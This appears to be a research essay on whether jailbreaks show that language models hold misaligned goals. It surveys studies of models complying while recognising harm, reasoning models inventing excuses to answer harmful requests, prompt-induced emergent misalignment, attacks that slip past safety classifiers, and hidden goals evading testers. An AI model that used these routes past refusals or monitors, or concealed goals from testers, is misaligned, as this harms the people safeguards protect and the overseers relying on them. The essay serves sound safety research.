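After training by reward, the models agreed to almost anything. They claimed to have carried out actions they could not perform, and wrote confidently about things that don't exist. On a test with invented names, the Llama model accepted them as real 97% of the time, up from 16% before the training. Removing Llama's refusal direction instead had no such effect, and it accepted 12.5%. A little further training brought the reward-trained model's rate down to 2%, but it still complied with most harmful requests. Admitting ignorance and refusing to do harm are evidently separate behaviours, and the reward training had weakened both.

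The models that imitated harmful answers changed most on personality questionnaires. Some of these differences may come from how hard the researchers trained each model, because the training settings differed. They also trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

### Changed weights and changed prompts

These results may not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks. After a weight-level attack, the harmful request is still in plain language, so a model that could recognise harm before can easily do so again. A prompt-based jailbreak often changes the request, which may hide the harm. The reward-trained models show that a model can recognise harm and still comply, but not how often this happens when someone disguises a request as code.

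Training on harmful answers can permanently damage a model's judgement, whereas a prompt does not change its parameters. A model that misses the harm in a disguised request may still recognise it in a plain one.

Even among weight-level attacks, the result seems to depend on how harm recognition is measured. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed its internal harm signal. Kabir and Tiganj found that training a model to imitate harmful answers badly damaged its stated judgements. The harm signal might survive in a model that can no longer state it, or Kabir and Tiganj's training may simply have been more destructive. Nobody has yet settled this by applying both measurements to the same models.

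### From recognising harm to having bad values

A model that recognises a request as harmful and complies anyway is not necessarily indifferent to the harm. We could often infer indifference in a person, because we assume that people's knowledge of harm can affect what they do. In a model, recognition of harm may have no effect on whether it complies, just as a working smoke detector may not be connected to the sprinklers.

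A language model may have the same kind of fault. It can learn during pretraining which requests people consider harmful, before it is trained to refuse them. Safety training may then tie refusal to other features of the input, such as familiar phrasing or chat-template markers, which is the shallow habit Millière describes. A jailbreak that removes those features would stop the refusal, even though the model still recognises the request as harmful.

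Alternatively, the harm signal may still influence the model's response but be outweighed by a competing aim, which could simply be to do what the user asks. Ball and colleagues looked for this competition in the larger Vicuna model and found that a helpfulness signal tended to rise as the harm signal fell, but they couldn't tell whether one was overriding the other.

The two explanations predict different responses to a stronger harm signal. If the signal is disconnected from refusal, strengthening it should not affect whether the model complies, but if something outweighs it, a strong enough signal should make the model refuse. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the right explanation varies by model, since the stronger signal made Qwen and Mistral refuse but mostly made Llama add warnings. However, their prompts were harmless and contained no jailbreak, so the results don't show whether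 a stronger signal would overcome one.

A malicious model would be more willing to help with a request because the request was harmful, so strengthening the harm signal should make it more likely to comply. Existing experiments weren't designed to test for this. Without such evidence, a high harm signal during a jailbreak shows that the model had information it could have used to refuse, which is compatible with good values, bad values or none.

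## Does a jailbreak release a standing tendency?

A model that detects that a request is harmful and answers anyway may already have had a tendency towards harm, which only its refusals suppressed. Or the jailbreak may have given it a new tendency. Philosophers have debated the same distinction for simpler things, such as glasses and electrical wires.

### Masked, acquired and mimicked tendencies

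On the simplest account, a fragile glass is just one that would break if struck. In general,

$$x \text{ is disposed to do } M \text{ in } C \iff \text{if } C \text{ held, } x \text{ would do } M.$$

By this standard every successful jailbreak reveals a disposition, because the model would give a harmful answer if it received that prompt. But this doesn't tell someone worried about misaligned goals what the model tends to do under ordinary conditions, or whether something is blocking that tendency.

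The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to the simple account. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would carry current if touched, but until then it is dead. Mark Johnston's example is a glass in packing material, which would survive a blow but is still fragile. The packing masks its fragility, or acts as what Alexander Bird calls an antidote. In David Lewis's example, someone who hates the sound of styrofoam hears a styrofoam dish being struck and tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but only because that person would break it.

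| Tendency | Ordinary example | What it would mean for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Packing protects a fragile glass | The model tends towards harm, and the jailbreak removes the refusals that block it |
| Acquired when tested | A device makes a dead wire live just before contact | The prompt gives the model a harmful tendency it lacked |
| Mimicked | Someone tears up a dish that isn't fragile | The attacker supplies the harmful aim and the model only the skill |

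The control view treats a jailbreak as mimicry. The persona view fits an acquired tendency better, at least while the model plays the new character. People who fear that a jailbreak exposes a hidden misaligned goal are thinking of a masked tendency.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it sturdy the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis still counts it as fragile because it is an exact copy of other fragile glasses from the same production line. In his view, what a thing is disposed to do depends on its own properties, given the laws of nature. A glass is fragile if it has some property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break, provided the glass kept that property long enough. Lewis calls this property the causal basis of the disposition.

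He adds that a glass could lose one causal basis for its fragility at the moment of the blow and gain another. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. Similarly, a jailbroken model might have had a harmful tendency beforehand but give a harmful answer because of something the prompt added, so the answer alone can't show whether the jailbreak released that tendency.

Refusal is part of the model, unlike packing material, which lies outside the glass it protects. Handfield argues in *Unfinkable dispositions* that nothing inside an object can mask its dispositions as packing does. If that is right, a model whose training stops it from helping with weapons lacks the tendency to help, rather than having a masked one, just as annealing a glass joint makes it less fragile. A safety classifier would still count as a mask, because it is a separate model. Philosophers disagree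 about whether something internal can be a mask, and refusal is a hard case. It is internal, but a small edit to the model's parameters can remove it and leave nearly everything else intact, which makes it more like packing than annealing.

Another difficulty, which David Manley and Ryan Wasserman call the problem of Achilles' heels, closely fits some jailbreaks. A concrete block might break if it landed on one particular corner at exactly the right angle. We wouldn't call the block fragile, because almost any other blow leaves it whole. A nonsense string that took a computer thousands of attempts to find exploits a weakness of this kind. A jailbreak that works in many ordinary wordings is better evidence of a general tendency.

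### Three tests

To find out which description fits, researchers can ask three things about a jailbroken model:

1. Does its harmful behaviour go beyond the request?
2. Does the behaviour persist after the jailbreak ends?
3. Does the behaviour also occur without an attacker?

A model that passes the first test does harm the attacker didn't ask for, so it is doing more than mimicking. The jailbreak could have released a tendency the model already had, or the model could have acquired the tendency from the jailbreak. The third test distinguishes these cases, because a tendency that appears without any jailbreak can't have been acquired from one.

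Whether jailbroken behavior persists is harder to interpret. A new conversation starts the same model afresh, unless the product carries over memories or files. So testing for persistence is informative mainly within a conversation, after the user has dropped the jailbreak or the developer has given instructions that cancel it.

A model could fail all three tests and still have a masked tendency if its refusals blocked that tendency whenever nobody was attacking. Removing the refusals directly is a better way to look for such a tendency. In open models, erasing the refusal direction seemed to leave their personalities unchanged.

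### How good jailbroken answers are

A jailbroken model is unlikely to go beyond a request that it can barely fulfil. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported success rate of 43% for harmful requests to GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. The full answers turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. The team then proposed a stricter score,

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

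in which "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A rambling answer with no useful content scores close to zero, as a refusal does.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making the models less capable. But a bad answer might also be a partial refusal. To rule that out, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the jailbreaks. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers.

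Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke them. If $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and $A_J$ its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak, the tax is

$$\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}.$$

In the philosophers' terms, the refusals were a mask that the researchers had made themselves, so they knew how accurate the models were without it. Where an instruction had imposed the refusals, a second instruction cancelling the first did not reduce accuracy. Long runs of sample answers and fine-tuning reduced it only a little. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, cut a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 91%, from 94% to about 8%.

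The loss was smaller when the refusals came from a company's own safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded school problems to involve crimes, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. PAIR and a similar attack then got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model was asked how much more one drug courier earned than another. It worked through the problem in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

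If a jailbreak only removed the refusals that held back a standing tendency, the model should do a harmful task about as well as a similar harmless one. Large losses in performance count against this idea. A jailbroken model that can no longer do school mathematics looks disrupted, as an image classifier is by an altered picture. But part of the loss may occur because a rewritten problem can omit something needed to solve it.

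Souly and colleagues named PAIR as one of the few attacks that really worked. But their score rewards specific and convincing answers, so a grader might give a high score to instructions that would fail in practice.

### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models, up to 405 billion parameters, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless biology and science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at that setting did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

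Nineteen of the jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and much of the stronger models' improvement came from better decoding. Role-play and other attacks without ciphers reduced the performance of every model above Haiku by less than 10%. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced performance more. The loss was greater on questions that needed several steps of reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mostly needed recall (12.0%). In a preliminary experiment on a longer task that Opus carried out as an agent, several jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. The team used a version of Opus trained only to be helpful, so reluctance probably doesn't explain the drop.

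One machine-found attack got past Anthropic's safety classifiers in 92–100% of cases and reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues think it misleads the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore the added text. This is the closest example to releasing a standing tendency by removing a barrier, as when a fragile glass is taken out of its packing. But the barrier here is a separate model, so we can't learn from the result what the main model's own refusals were suppressing.

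The two studies used different attacks, which may explain some of their disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues saw the largest losses when another model rewrote the question, a method Zhu and colleagues did not test. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

The argument from lost competence is therefore now weak for the most capable models, except on tasks that require a lot of reasoning. But competent answers don't show that the model had a harmful tendency either. The control view also predicts them, since a capable model would work well for whoever controls it.

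### Harm that nobody requested

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a prompt can have the same effect. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it harmless questions on other topics, such as its wishes or philosophy. In one condition the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to earlier questions, and in the other the same words appeared as extracts from documents.

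Gemini gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice was presented as an assistant's own answers than when it was presented as documents, where the rate stayed below 1%. The difference hardly changed when the researchers dropped every question that touched on money, physical danger, medicine or crime. For example, when a user who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for help, Gemini recommended that they cut off their existing friends and force themselves to sink or swim. With the same examples presented as documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

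Gemini's bad advice went well beyond the subject of the examples, so mimicry describes it poorly, but it looks more like an acquired tendency than a released one. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the style of a harmful text, 54.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when they gave the same instruction with a harmless text of the same length. The model seems to adopt whatever pattern it infers it should continue. This can be explained without a suppressed wish to do harm, and the researchers accept that ordinary instruction following would predict the same result.

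The effect also varied greatly between models. It was smaller in Grok 4.1, and the bad pattern had little effect on that model when the text came from a software tool instead of the assistant. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. The examples were not a jailbreak in the usual sense, because no harmful request followed them. The questions also tested only the models' answers, and a model that gives reckless advice might still not deceive anyone or seek power while carrying out a task.

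### After the jailbreak

The closest evidence on persistence suggests that these effects are easy to reverse. Two versions of the attack produced misaligned answers from Gemini 40–56% of the time. Liu and colleagues then added a system message, an instruction from the developer, telling Gemini to treat the block of examples as untrusted evidence. With this message, none of the 105 answers in each condition was misaligned. The examples were still in the conversation, so Gemini could process the harmful text without giving misaligned answers.

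On Gemini, bad behavior spread to unrelated questions most strongly with two to eight examples about money. The effect weakened with more examples because the model began to refuse. Ordinary jailbreaks made of sample answers, by contrast, succeed more often as more examples are added. This is some reason to think that getting a model to answer a harmful request and making it behave badly in general are different effects, although the results come from different models.

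Role-play can wear off too, as it partly did for Qwen after a few harmless questions. A stricter experiment would delete the jailbreak partway through a conversation, keep the model's harmful replies, and measure how quickly refusals returned. If the model kept giving harmful replies, the earlier ones might be acting as new examples.

### Self-jailbreaking

The best evidence on the third test comes from Yong and Bach, whose reasoning models invented their own excuses for answering harmful requests. They compared models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, before and after training on mathematics, science or code. They gave each model the 313 harmful requests that Souly and colleagues had collected, in plain language and with no jailbreak. Before the reasoning training, fewer than 5% of the requests got a harmful answer. Afterwards, 60–95% did. (The researchers counted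 answers as harmful from a fairly low threshold, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.)

The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them whether each request was safe, they correctly labelled 95–99% as unsafe. Reasoning that contained excuses also described the request as harmful or illegal more than 85% of the time. The excuses didn't come directly from the training examples. Yong and Bach found none of the excuses' common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the 1,000 examples used to train one of the models.

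To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers stopped one model just after it wrote an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They then compared how the original and rewritten sentences changed the model's internal state.

| | Change in compliance signal | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with an excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement without one | −0.2 | +0.1 |

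So the excuses made the model more compliant and made it assess the request as less harmful. But only 20–60% of the harmful answers followed an excuse. Something else must have changed in the rest, most likely a general readiness to comply. In the one model examined closely, the compliance signal for harmful requests went from strongly negative before the reasoning training to strongly positive after it.

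The researchers also strengthened the model's perception of harm just after it had written an excuse. The more they strengthened it, the more often the model refused, which is the opposite of what a malicious model would do. This model apparently tended to do what it was asked unless the harm seemed serious enough, and the excuses lowered its resistance to complying.

Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training restored refusal rates to above 95%, with no loss of reasoning ability. About 37% of the safe responses still contained excuses for complying, even though the model refused, so the added examples reduced compliance without removing the tendency to look for reasons to comply.

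These models complied without an attacker, in that nobody disguised a request or argued for it. But users still made every request, and every request was harmful. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can give a model a standing tendency to comply with harmful requests, not that it can create a tendency to do harm that nobody wants. It is hard to say whether the reasoning training created the readiness to comply or removed refusals that had been masking it. Either way, the training changed the model's parameters, so the effect carried over to every new conversation, unlike the effect of a prompt.

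Models can drift from the Assistant character in emotional conversations, even when nobody makes a harmful request. Cases like this are closer to what people fear from a misaligned goal. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. One report involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

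### Which jailbreaks pass which tests

| Kind of jailbreak | Beyond the request? | Persists? | Without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-found strings | No sign of it | No sign of it | No |
| Re-encoding | No; weaker models do less than asked | No sign of it | No |
| Long runs of sample answers | Yes, on some models | Not after a system message | No |
| Gradual escalation | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Partly; models can drift in ordinary conversations |
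| Role-play | No direct evidence | Partly; harmless questions weaken it | Partly, through the same drift |
| False justifications | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Partly; some models invent their own excuses |

No kind of jailbreak clearly passes all three tests. Machine-found strings and ciphers come closest to exploiting a mere weakness, one that ordinary use would rarely expose. Long runs of sample answers can produce harm that nobody requested, but the examples seem to create the tendency, and a single instruction can cancel it. The case for an existing tendency is strongest for false justifications. If a model makes excuses for a user who has offered none, it is already inclined to help, and a user who supplies the excuse exploits that inclination. To show that a jailbreak had released a wish to do harm, researchers would need to see the model do harm unprompted after losing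 its refusals, without any examples of bad behaviour to continue.

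## What the record of broken safeguards says about misalignment

One jailbreak reveals little about whether a model has harmful aims of its own, but a long record of broken safeguards may be evidence about how well developers can correct models. Developers handle jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour in much the same way. They find a failure in testing, train the model not to repeat it and test again. If that method keeps failing against jailbreaks, it may also fail against misaligned goals.

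### The argument from precedent

Researchers spent a decade trying to stop tiny changes to pictures from fooling image classifiers, and attackers broke most of their defences. Since 2022 developers have patched one jailbreak after another, and users have kept finding new ones. By analogy, if a developer catches a model deceiving someone in a test and trains it to stop, the model may stop deceiving only in that test.

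Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who attacked chat models through altered pictures, told people working on alignment in 2024 that they had a much harder problem than image researchers had faced, and maybe less time to solve it (quoted in Willison 2024). He said it was relatively easy to make a model look aligned. GPT-4 would refuse to explain how to end all human life, but an attacker could ask the same question in countless other ways and get an answer. Image researchers only wanted a classifier to keep giving the original label, and its mistakes were essentially trivial to find. Yet they had made very little progress, he said, after more than 9,000 papers in ten years.

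This is a good reason not to trust a model just because it refuses a plain request. It is a weaker reason to expect alignment training to fail, because a problem can be harder to define and still offer more ways to make progress. For example, developers can give reasons to a language model but not to an image classifier. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behaviour reduced Claude's misconduct far more when the examples also discussed ethical reasons. That is direct evidence about training against misaligned behaviour, so it should count for more than an analogy with image classifiers, although it comes from one model in one kind of test.

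### Why the image defences failed

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame much of the failure on poor testing. Most of the defences looked effective until someone evaluated them properly, often with standard attacks that existed before the defence was published. Some defences relied on randomness, or on a step through which an attacker couldn't compute a gradient. Attackers broke most of these by averaging over the randomness or replacing the step with a smooth approximation.

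Schwinn and colleagues define what a proper test would have to measure. Let $f$ be the model, $C(x)$ the set of altered inputs an attacker may use in place of $x$, and $d$ a measure of how much two outputs differ. The worst an attacker can do is

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)} d\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Researchers can rarely compute the worst case exactly, but they can sometimes bound it from both sides. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, and a certificate, a mathematical proof about the model, shows that it is no worse than some limit. Researchers have certificates for some small image classifiers, though even there a wide gap often remains between the two bounds. Chat models are far larger and an attacker may write anything, so in practice researchers have only attacks. An unbroken safeguard may therefore be strong, or nobody may have tried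 the right attack.

Image researchers could also catch a faulty test by letting the attacker change a picture without limit. Such an attacker can always win, if only by swapping in another picture, so if a defence seemed to survive, the test was faulty. This check doesn't work for chat models, because in 2025 even unlimited attacks often failed unless people put a lot of work into them. Human attackers still did better than automated ones, so Schwinn and colleagues suspected that automated tests made models look more robust than they were.

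If bad testing explains part of the record of broken defenses for image classifiers, that record is weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved. But bad testing also makes apparent success less reassuring, especially for misalignment, which is harder to test for than image errors. Anyone can tell that a classifier is wrong when it labels a panda a gibbon, but people disagree about which of a language model's answers are harmful, and a misaligned goal may appear only in situations that no tester thought to create.

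### Attackers and ordinary use

An attacker searches a huge number of possible inputs for one of the worst, which ordinary users almost never enter by chance. A misaligned goal can cause bad behavior without an attacker. Every jailbreak patch could therefore fail even if alignment training had given the model good aims in normal use.

The difference shrinks when a model has enough users, because rare failures then matter even if no attacker is looking for them. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a developer who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but it will happen about 1,000 times over a billion conversations.

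The precedent would also apply more closely if the model itself did the searching. A model with a hidden goal that could tell when it was being tested might behave well until it met a situation its training had not covered. Its developers would then face an adversary, as the designers of image defences did. But this assumes that the model has a hidden goal, so the record of broken defences only suggests how hard such a goal would be to remove and can't be evidence that the model has one.

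### Safeguards in 2026

By 2026 some safeguards were holding up much better than others. In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, compared four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as personas, encodings and false claims of authority. They assembled 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced attacker designed another 500. The 360 test requests concerned cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas.

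| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over 14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over 14,000, if one exists |

The last column is the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Many of those jailbreaks were variations on one idea, and an attacker needs only one that works. A stricter cost estimate that accounts for this is 102–206 dollars for Grok and 307–581 dollars for Gemini in four of the five areas. In biology, no random combination was universal against either model, so the estimate for both is over 14,000 dollars. The jailbreak counts are probably too low, because the automatic graders missed about 24% of the answers that people judged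 to be real jailbreaks.

The bound for the two strongest models comes from the chance that 1,000 random combinations would all fail. If a share $p$ of combinations were universal, that chance would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. The team can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such combinations are universal, and it used this bound to estimate the cost of the search. The bound applies only to attacks built from the same components in the same way.

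Other tests in 2026 gave equally uneven results. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but three simple attacks succeeded in 98–100% of attempts in every area. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. Newer Claude models, by contrast, have resisted known attacks increasingly well. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Fable's suspension in June cut the test short.

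The DeepSeek result supports the argument from precedent less than it seems to. The argument depends on cases where developers tried a fix and attackers then broke it, and DeepSeek may never have tried to fix the old jailbreak. Some other companies also seem to have neglected the problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, and that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

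### Attacks outside the tests

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers and tend to work best on the most robust models. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the clean results for Fable and Sol are "not a certificate of safety".

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But The Decoder reported that experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed one in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, which may partly explain why the two results differ, but the institute could not check the final version.

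OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The security company Penligent cautions that the public evidence doesn't show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could repeat the UK institute's attacks on the model.

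Attackers can still break the best safeguards, but they need more skill and effort than they used to. Anthropic says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Patching has not stopped every attack, as the history of adversarial images suggested, but that history was a poorer guide to how much harder some developers could make attacks.

Nobody outside the companies can see the whole record. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements, and developers usually grade reports by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives companies a reason to play down serious findings. Failed attacks are also easy to overlook, because an attacker who gives up has little to post online.

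### What better safeguards change

In June, days after the release of Fable 5, an attacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic disputed this in a statement to SecurityWeek, published in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which Anthropic called a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models. The company said that its strongest protections were safety classifiers that run separately from the model, and that the attack had not disabled them.

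If Anthropic is right, Pliny's claim is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak a month later. But Anthropic also conceded in its reply that users could still get past the model's own refusals, and that it was relying on other systems to stop the dangerous answers. By Wei and colleagues' definition, getting a model to answer a request it had refused is a jailbreak whether or not the answer is dangerous.

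*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A tester who sent the same cyberattack requests to both would presumably find Fable much safer, but the difference would come from the safeguards, not from the underlying model's inclinations.

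Anthropic used a similar fix for the bypass that led to the US government's restrictions. It trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. To a user, a request blocked by the classifier looks much like one the model has learned to refuse.

FAR.AI's figures help distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of its safeguards. When Timm and colleagues sent their requests to Fable without any jailbreak, the system blocked all of them before the model could answer. Gemini's system blocked 97–100% of the biology requests in advance but no more than 3% in any other area. Biology was also the only area in which random combinations produced no universal jailbreak of Gemini. A filter for biology seems a simpler and more likely explanation than Gemini caring more about biological risks than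 about explosives.

GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern less well. Its system blocked less than 3% of the chemistry requests in advance, yet no universal jailbreak worked in chemistry. The model itself may have refused, or other filters may have caught its reasoning or answers. If the model refused, that is some evidence that safety training taught it a fairly broad rule.

Developers can also make jailbreaks less useful by removing dangerous knowledge from the model. The Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. This approach suits a model whose parameters are public, because anyone who downloads it can leave out a separate classifier.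 But removing knowledge does not reduce the model's tendency to help with attacks.

Both measures could still limit the damage from a misaligned model. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent does so whether they result from a user's request or the model's own goals. It is less likely to catch a model that pursues its goals through actions that look ordinary, such as writing slightly worse code.

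### Severity and disposition

Companies are now trying to agree on how to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating system. It also covers scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

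These scales measure danger to the world, which a company needs to know when deciding how fast to respond, but they don't measure the model's aims. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

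A scale for misalignment would need different criteria. A jailbreak would score higher if it worked in many ordinary wordings, if the model recognised the harm, and above all if the model went on to do harm nobody had asked for. A nonsense string that extracted a dangerous recipe might score near the bottom, while a harmless-looking conversation in which a model began to deceive its user would score near the top.

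### A rule with a meaning

In one respect, jailbreaks are better evidence about alignment than adversarial images are. Developers try to teach a chat model not to help people cause serious harm, so a model that refuses one wording of a harmful request and accepts another has not applied that rule consistently. An image classifier is given only labelled pictures, so when a faint pattern of pixels fools it, it hasn't broken a rule that anyone explicitly tried to teach it. The argument that jailbreaks show inner misalignment therefore deserves an answer even from people who think adversarial images have nothing to do with goals.

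For the same reason, resistance to jailbreaks can also be informative. If a model without separate classifiers refused harmful requests in languages, formats and stories that its safety training never covered, that would be good evidence that it had learned something close to the intended rule. An image classifier's resistance to small pixel changes gives no comparable evidence about values.

Schwinn and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are hard to interpret as evidence because alignment and robustness are hard to separate in a language model. A harmful answer may mean that the developer never taught the model the right behaviour, or that the attacker disrupted behaviour the model had learned. They add that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A tester who treats every jailbreak as a sign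 of misaligned goals will therefore reject some models that are aligned but not robust.

### How much evidence a jailbreak provides

Suppose that there are two possible explanations for a jailbroken model. Either it learned the rule against helping with serious harm badly ($B$), or it learned the rule but is gullible ($G$). Suppose also that they seem equally likely at first. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of $B$ after some evidence $E$ as

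$$P(B\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid B)+P(E\mid G)}.$$

The better one explanation predicts the evidence compared with the other, the more the evidence supports it. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how much the choice of evidence matters.

| Evidence | Probability if the rule was badly learned | Probability if the model is gullible | Resulting probability that the rule was badly learned |
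|---|---|---|---|
| Some jailbreak exists | 0.99 | 0.95 | 51% |
| The model complies while judging the request harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

Attackers can try millions of inputs, so they will almost certainly find a jailbreak whether the model has misaligned goals or is only gullible. Finding one is therefore very weak evidence of misalignment. But a model fooled into complying should usually judge the request harmless, so if it complies while judging the request harmful, gullibility is a much worse explanation.

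Jailbreaks aren't independent pieces of evidence, so a long list of them can seem like stronger evidence than it is. Once an attacker has found one way into a model, both explanations predict that there will be more, and many of the 385 that worked on Grok were built from the same few components. Treating 100 jailbreaks as independent pieces of evidence like the one in the first row would wrongly multiply the odds by $(0.99/0.95)^{100}$, or about 62, and raise the probability to 98%.

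The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are also too simple for real jailbreaks, because models mostly still recognize harm during role-play but often fail to when the request looks like computer code. Timm and colleagues asked their four models to label each of the 360 requests, and counted 1,439 of the 1,440 results as harmful. This is weaker evidence for the second row than it appears, because the team counted a blocked question as a "harmful" label and asked about the plain requests, without the jailbreaks that later worked.

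Neither kind of evidence separates a badly learned rule from a hidden goal if it is equally likely under both. Suppose the prior probabilities are 45% for a badly learned rule, 5% for a hidden goal and 50% for gullibility. The model then complies with a request it judges harmful, which has a probability of 80% under either of the first two explanations and 20% under gullibility. The probability of a badly learned rule rises to 72% and that of a hidden goal to 8%, so the first is still nine times as likely as the second.

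| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Badly learned rule | 45% | 72% |
| Hidden goal | 5% | 8% |
| Gullibility | 50% | 20% |

The evidence makes a hidden goal more likely, but only because it makes gullibility less likely. A badly learned rule is still nine times as likely as a hidden goal, just as it was before the evidence. People who disagreed about how common hidden goals are will therefore still disagree.

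### Could a model with a hidden goal resist jailbreaks?

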